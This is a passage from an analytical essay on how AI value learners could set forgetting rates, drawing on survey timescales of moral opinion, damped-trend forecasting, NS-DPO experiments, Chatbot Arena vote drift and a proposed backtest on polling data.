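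With a larger β, the slope would respond to the turn sooner but would also respond more to sampling error. A poll that is 1.6 points too high raises the slope by 0.08 points a year with β = 0.1 and by 0.4 with β = 0.5. In a four-year forecast, the 0.4-point error in the slope alone adds 1.6 points.

Better tuning can't remove overshoot entirely, because any learner with fixed weights that follows a steady trend without lag must overshoot after a sudden lasting shift. A steady trend is equivalent to a small jump every year, so the lag on a trend is the sum of the gaps that one such jump leaves in all the following years. If the lag is zero, those gaps must add up to zero. The learner starts behind the jump, so it must later get ahead of it. By a rough calculation, Brown's version of the slope method would follow a lasting seven-point drop about one point too far before recovering. *Dynamics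 of Exponential Smoothing with Trend and Seasonal Terms* concludes that this version is "critically damped", giving the fastest possible response without overshoot, but in control engineering critical damping rules out repeated swings around the target, not a single overshoot.

Forecasters often compromise by letting the slope die away. In a damped trend, the forecast for k years ahead is

Lₜ + (φ + φ² + … + φᵏ)Tₜ,

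where φ is a damping number between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the φ in the panel studies). With φ = 0.8, the learner in 2022 would have predicted 75% for 2026 instead of 78%. That is still ten points too high, because damping can flatten a rise but can't predict a fall.

The method has a good record. Gardner and McKenzie (2011), in *Why the damped trend works*, fitted it to 3,003 series from a forecasting competition, mostly business and economic data. The best fit included some slope in about 99% of the series and a damped slope in 84% or 70%, depending on how they chose the starting values. This is a reason to take slopes seriously, but the series contain few measurements of moral opinion, and a method can fit most series well and still fail at the turning points.

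Gardner and McKenzie also interpret φ as a measure of how long trends last. In their model, a trend continues from each period to the next with probability φ, so the average trend lasts 1/(1 − φ) periods. If the rise in support for same-sex marriage in the survey record were typical and trends lasted 26 years on average, φ would be about 0.96. The forecast made in 2022 would then have levelled off at 71 + 25 × 1.7, or 113% of the public. Working in logits would keep the forecast below 100%, but the estimate of φ would still be based on a single completed rise.

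## Whether survey timescales can set the rate for AI value learners

Every formula for choosing a forgetting rate needs a number that describes how opinion changes. Surveys seem the obvious place to get one, and the argument for using them runs as follows:

1. Changes in moral opinion have typical lifespans, which repeated surveys can measure.
2. A value learner should follow changes that last and ignore changes that don't.
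3. The forgetting factor determines how long a change must last before the learner follows it.
4. So the measured lifespans determine the right forgetting factor.

The argument would work if temporary changes were all short and lasting ones all long. Suppose every temporary shift had a half-life of six weeks, like the extra support for Black Lives Matter in 2020. A learner with a half-life of two years would adopt only about 5% of each temporary shift, but 97% of a sudden lasting shift within ten years.

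### Lifespans overlap and differ by issue

Changes in moral attitudes can reverse after a few years or after decades, so there is no length of time after which a developer can safely assume that a change will last. The share of Americans wanting less immigration rose for four years and then fell back to its earlier level. Support for the death penalty rose for 28 years before it began to fall.

A forgetting factor also discounts old data gradually, so a learner with a five-year half-life starts to follow every change on the first day, rather than waiting five years and then accepting it. As a result, it picks up part of each long swing and lags behind each trend.

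The best reply is to give each issue its own rate. Coggins and colleagues built and classified 66 measures of opinion on particular policies because opinion moves differently from one policy to another. A developer could use records like these to give a value learner a longer memory for immigration than for gay rights. This answers much of the objection, but a single issue can change in several ways at once. American views on racial inequality, for example, had both a long trend and a smaller political cycle. A developer would also have to choose a rate for new issues, which have no record.

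### The timescales themselves change

Setting a separate rate for each issue works only if each issue keeps behaving as it did before. A developer who studied immigration in 2016 would have had half a century of Gallup polls, with no sign in recent presidencies that opinion moved against the party in power. From 2017, opinion moved against the party in power under every president. A developer who calibrated a learner on same-sex marriage in 2022 would have used 26 years of rising support, just before support began to fall.

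Developers could re-estimate the timescales whenever new polls arrive. But they can measure how long a change lasts only after it has ended, and a political cycle can take sixteen years. They would also have to decide how much weight to give old evidence about timescales, which is the same kind of problem the timescales were meant to solve.

Most of the measurements are also American, and some American trends, such as the fall in implicit racial bias, did not appear in the study of 33 other countries.

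### A lasting change can be for the worse

Knowing exactly how long changes in moral attitudes last wouldn't show which changes a system ought to follow. Support for the death penalty rose by 38 points between 1966 and 1994 and has since fallen by 31. Both changes lasted for decades, so a learner that correctly followed lasting changes would have followed both. But they can't both have been moral improvements, whatever one thinks of the death penalty.

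Brief concern can also be justified. Public concern about a famine may fade with the news coverage while people are still starving. A learner that ignored the concern because it was brief would treat the public's loss of attention as a moral judgment.

A defender of the proposal can reply that the learner is only meant to estimate what people think, and that people should decide separately how an AI system acts on the estimate. This division is reasonable, but it makes the proposal more modest, because the timescales then help to estimate opinion and no longer justify adopting that opinion as a standard.

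The kidney experiment by Keswani and colleagues illustrates the difficulty over a much shorter period. The 404 people in the main analysis changed their answer to a repeated case 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. That could reflect tiredness or clearer priorities, and a developer can't tell which from the timescale of the change.

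Sometimes a learner shouldn't discard either set. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) simulated people who were still finding out what their choices led to. For example, someone may not know which of two buttons delivers an apple and which a banana. Her first press is no evidence of her tastes, but if she gets a banana and then switches buttons, she probably prefers apples. A learner that forgot the first press couldn't infer this, because it wouldn't know she had switched. In a larger simulation, a system that wrongly assumed people's behaviour was settled did barely better than guessing.

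### When the learner influences the opinions it learns from

Most people in past surveys had never asked an AI system for advice. If many people now use one, its answers may affect the opinions its developer later collects. *Constructive Alignment* describes a mathematical framework for this situation, in which the system's actions can change the preferences by which people later judge it. One possible failure is lock-in, where the system holds people to their old preferences.

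A small calculation illustrates how this could mislead a developer. Suppose that opinion jumps by ten points and would have stayed there. The learner's estimate starts at the old level and moves towards the new one, while the public moves towards the system's answers by a tenth of the gap per year. (The tenth is an assumption, not a measurement.) The two meet at a point that depends on their speeds:

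surviving share of the jump = a/(a + k),

where a is the learner's rate, as before, and k = 0.1 is the public's. With a half-life of one year, 8.7 of the ten points survive. With five years 5.8 survive, and with ten years only 4.1.

A developer using the ten-year learner would see a ten-point jump shrink by more than half, with a half-life of about four years. The learner's long memory would have caused this decline, but the developer could reasonably conclude that most of the jump had been temporary, which would seem to confirm that a long memory was right.

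Developers could avoid some of this by taking timescales from surveys that predate widespread use of AI, or by comparing users with people who don't use the system. But the older surveys may describe a process that no longer operates, and users may differ from non-users for other reasons. There would also be few non-users to compare if nearly everyone used such systems.

### How current methods choose a rate

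The method that Son and colleagues propose, non-stationary direct preference optimization (NS-DPO), is the clearest existing example of a language model trained with a forgetting factor. It modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on people's comparisons without first building a separate model of what they like. NS-DPO minimises

loss = −Σ γ^(T−t−1) × ln σ(h).

The sum runs over all the comparisons. For each one, h measures how much more strongly the model favours the answer the person picked over the one they rejected, compared with before training. The function σ(h) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ) turns this into the probability that the model assigns to the person's choice. A confident wrong prediction adds a lot to the loss, unless the comparison is old. With γ = 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

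Son and colleagues first tested NS-DPO on a small simulation with 100 time steps and 20 comparisons per step. The simulated preferences stayed fixed for 33 steps, changed gradually over the next 33, and then stayed fixed again. They then tested how well each method predicted 100 new comparisons at step 101. Ordinary DPO did worst. A sliding window, which uses only the most recent steps and weights them equally, eventually matched NS-DPO but needed more training, even with its best length of 33 steps. Longer windows included contradictory older comparisons and did worse.

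NS-DPO was less sensitive to the choice of γ. Its accuracy stayed above 80% for every value the researchers tried between 0.5 and 0.97, which correspond to half-lives of one to 23 steps. This held even at γ = 0.97, where about a third of the total weight falls on comparisons from before the preferences settled. The method is therefore easy to use, but the experiment provides little guidance on which γ to choose.

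The researchers then trained the seven-billion-parameter language model Llama 2. Besides the dataset based on survey answers from different countries, they made two in which reward models, programs that score answers, labelled the comparisons instead of people. One had 10,000 comparisons, and its labels switched from one reward model's preferences to another's at step 51, 66 or 81. NS-DPO did much better than ordinary DPO when the switch was late and reversed nearly all the labels, and about equally well when it reversed 70% or fewer. In the other dataset, the labels changed gradually from favoring helpfulness to favoring safety, and NS-DPO was more than ten percentage points more accurate than ordinary DPO. The two methods performed equally well when preferences didn't change. Giving the model the time step of each comparison, without discounting, made no meaningful difference. The Llama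 2 tests did not include a sliding window, so only the small simulation provides evidence that NS-DPO learns faster than a sliding window does.

For two of the three Llama 2 datasets, the researchers set γ to 0.95. For the third they used

γ = 1 − ln(100)/(100 − t*),

where t* is the step at which preferences switch. A switch at step 51 gives γ = 0.91, and one at step 81 gives 0.76. Outside a simulation, a developer would have to estimate t*. The researchers also assigned comparisons to steps themselves, some of them at random, so the half-life of 13.5 steps that γ = 0.95 implies could mean two weeks or thirteen years.

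In other methods, a step covers a definite but very short period. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) describes a version of DPO that varies over the turns of a conversation, where timescales from national polls are irrelevant. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an assistant an explicit record of its user's preferences, which the assistant can revise when, for example, the user's favourite drink changes. The summarising system in *PREFER* (2026) learns which aspects of a product a simulated user cares about. When the researchers switched the user's interest from one aspect to another, the system adapted with a lag because it received feedback only after each interaction.

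*PEARL* makes the strongest case against a single rate. Someone who starts to prefer detailed answers to short ones probably still wants them to be accurate, so a system that discounts all old feedback equally has to relearn a preference that never changed. Its method compares each prediction error with the user's recent average. If the error is unusually large, the system becomes less certain about only the features involved. In a test on ratings from 1,500 people, with some of their preferences artificially reversed, the method beat those that forget everything equally by 3 to 10 percentage points.

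This supports separate rates for separate issues, but it doesn't solve the problem of temporary swings. The system forgets when new data differ from its predictions, and a sudden change that will fade in six weeks can differ from them as much as one that will last. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of the field, treats the weight on new data as one part of a larger decision about which values a system should preserve, update or apply only in some contexts.

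### Drift in real human feedback

All the experiments above use simulated changes. The best measurement of drift in real feedback comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one, a tie or "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month.

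This standard changed twelve times as fast as support for same-sex marriage, which rose by 1.7 points a year in one of the fastest lasting moral trends in American polls. A learner with a one-year half-life stays within about 2.5 points of the marriage trend. It would need a half-life of one month to stay as close to the trend in "both are bad" votes.

In the 2024 votes where visitors did pick a winner, the share that went to the stronger model hardly changed over the months. So people had become harder to satisfy without changing their minds about which answers were better. A developer who collected both kinds of judgment would need a fast forgetting rate for whether an answer is good enough, but could use a much slower one for which of two answers is better.

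The rise also appeared among repeat visitors, so a change in who was voting probably doesn't explain it. However, Chen and colleagues identified visitors by network address, so some "repeat visitors" may have been several people. The rise remained after the researchers allowed for the language, content and difficulty of what people asked. They couldn't tell whether people had raised their standards or started checking answers more closely. The data end in 2024 and concern the quality of answers, not moral questions.

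There are ways to deal with such drift besides forgetting. Chen and colleagues used votes on other unchanged models to estimate how much harsher visitors had become each month, then subtracted this from the votes on the model they were studying. This reduced the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19. A developer who regularly asked people about the same fixed set of answers could therefore correct old judgments instead of discarding them. The correction would be harder to interpret on moral questions, because a change in how people judge a fixed case may be what the learner is supposed to detect.

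*Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2009) tested forgetting rates on more than 100 million dated film ratings, which about half a million Netflix customers gave over six years. Koren tried a range of exponential decay rates and checked how well each predicted customers' later ratings. Predictions improved consistently as forgetting slowed, and were best with no forgetting. Customers' tastes did change, but each had rated few films, and old ratings still helped to establish which films appeal to the same people. Koren got better results by keeping all the ratings and modelling how customers and films had changed.

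Film ratings are not moral judgments, but the result agrees with the panel surveys, where a person's answer from four years ago was usually about as informative as one from two years ago. The result applies less to a learner that estimates a national average, because a poll of 1,000 people provides plenty of new data each year.

### A test on the survey record

Instead of inferring a forgetting rate from lifespans, developers could find out which rate would have worked best. For each survey question, they would calculate the learner's estimate after every poll,

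mₜ = γmₜ₋₁ + (1 − γ)yₜ,

where yₜ is the result of the poll in year t. They would use mₜ as the forecast for two, four and eight years later, and find the γ with the smallest average squared error at each distance:

error(γ, k) = average of (yₜ₊ₖ − mₜ)², for k = 2, 4 and 8.

They would choose γ using polls up to, say, 2010, then keep it fixed and check the resulting forecasts against later polls and answers to similar questions in other countries.

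Comparing the most accurate γ at each of the three distances would help show how opinion moves. If opinion moves at random and doesn't return to a stable level, the best estimate of its present level is also the best forecast for any later year, so the same γ should be most accurate at all three distances. If opinion swings temporarily around a stable level, the most accurate γ should be larger at longer distances, because more of today's swing will have disappeared by then. If opinion follows a steady trend, a γ of zero should always be most accurate, since any memory adds to the lag.

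As an example of the calculation, the table compares two forecasts of the share of Gallup respondents wanting less immigration. One repeats the latest poll, as a learner with γ = 0 would. The other stays at 38%, the 2016 figure, as a learner with an extremely long memory might.

| Forecast made in | Latest poll | Result two years later | Error of latest poll | Error of a constant 38% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
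| 2020 | 28% | 38% | −10 | 0 |
| 2021 | 31% | 41% | −10 | −3 |
| 2022 | 38% | 55% | −17 | −17 |
| 2023 | 41% | 30% | +11 | +8 |
| 2024 | 55% | 29% | +26 | +9 |

Across the five immigration forecasts, the typical error is 16 points for the latest poll and nine for the constant 38%. On same-sex marriage, the latest poll would have done better than a long memory. During the long rise in support, it was typically 3.4 points too low as a two-year forecast, while a learner with a ten-year half-life would eventually have been about 27 points too low. A single γ fitted to both questions would suit neither. The immigration forecasts all come from one swing, and the 38% was chosen with hindsight, so they illustrate the method but don't establish a rate.

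No published study appears to have run this test on moral opinion, though several come close. *The Dyad Ratios Algorithm for Estimating Latent Public Opinion* (Stimson, 2017) describes a long-used method that combines many survey questions into one measure of the public's mood about government policy. The method smooths this measure exponentially, using the weight on new data that gives the smallest forecasting error. However, that weight is fitted to the same data being smoothed, and the smoothing is meant to remove sampling error, not to identify which changes last. With yearly data, the weight on new polls often reaches 1, which means no smoothing. This agrees with the earlier calculation that sampling error alone justifies only a short memory.

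*A Dynamic, Ordinal Gaussian Process Item Response Theoretic Model* (2025) forecasts Americans' answers to questions about the economy from one to twelve months ahead. The researchers set the model's timescale for attitude change at twelve months, to capture yearly shifts, rather than estimating it. Strimling and colleagues' tests of argument-based forecasts used the right questions and distances, predicting the 2018 GSS from data ending two, four and eight years earlier. Their no-change forecast is the learner with γ = 0, and its typical errors were 2.9, 4.8 and 6.7 points. They didn't try any longer memory, so a fitted γ would have to beat these figures. At all three distances, extending past trends did better than assuming no change, which suggests that for many questions the best learner would either have a very short memory or also estimate a slope.

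### What could go wrong with the test

The GSS covers 52 years, enough for only six eight-year periods that don't overlap. If developers keep half of them for checking, only three are left for choosing each γ. Forecasting errors often change little near the best γ, so many values would probably do about equally well. Pooling similar issues would help, if developers decided which issues were similar before seeing the results.

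Surveys also miss many short-lived concerns. Stimson notes that American pollsters asked about fear of communists at home from 1950 to 1952 and never before or since, so nobody can use that question to test an eight-year forecast. The test would therefore include mostly issues that stayed important enough for pollsters to keep asking about, and its rates could be badly wrong for a new panic. Changes in survey method, such as the GSS's move to the web in 2021, would also cause errors.

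The check in other countries could use versions of Stimson's policy measure, which researchers have built for Britain, France and Mexico, among others. Attitudes to policy are only partly moral, but some surveys measure moral attitudes more directly. *Beyond Shared Thresholds* (2026) uses a German panel survey with 13 rounds of questions about refugees, including whether people feel compassion for them and would accept them as neighbours. Thirteen rounds would be enough for a first comparison with American opinion on immigration, though probably not for a reliable eight-year forecast.

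The developers should also decide in advance what would count as failure. A demanding standard would require separate rates for each issue to predict later polls better than both the latest poll and one rate shared by all issues. If they didn't, the measured timescales would have no practical value for setting γ.

### Several rates instead of one

Even if the test succeeded, it would be safer to keep a range of rates for each issue than to rely on the one that did best. A developer can run a fast learner and a slow one on the same data and compare them. Suppose their half-lives were one year and ten years, and both started before the 2020 poll with an estimate that 38% wanted less immigration. By 2024 the fast learner's estimate would have been 47% and the slow one's 38%. By 2026 the estimates would have been 34% and 37%.

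The developer would have seen from the nine-point gap in 2024 that the answer depended on whether the change would last. A single learner would not have shown this, because its estimate looks equally certain whether opinion has been steady for decades or has just moved by 14 points in a year. On some questions the choice of rate hardly matters. The share of Americans who find extramarital affairs acceptable was 7% in 2001 and 8% in 2025, so fast and slow learners would give nearly the same estimate.

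The gap between the two learners' estimates doesn't show which estimate is more accurate. On same-sex marriage in 2022, the fast learner would have estimated 69% and the slow one 51%, and the fast one was much closer both to opinion at the time and to opinion four years later. On immigration in 2024, the slow learner was closer to later opinion. A system doesn't always have to choose between them. If someone asks what Americans think about immigration, it can give the latest figure and add that opinion has recently changed a lot. If it has to act on people's values, it can treat a wide gap as a reason to ask them why they have changed their minds, or to put off decisions that would be hard to reverse.
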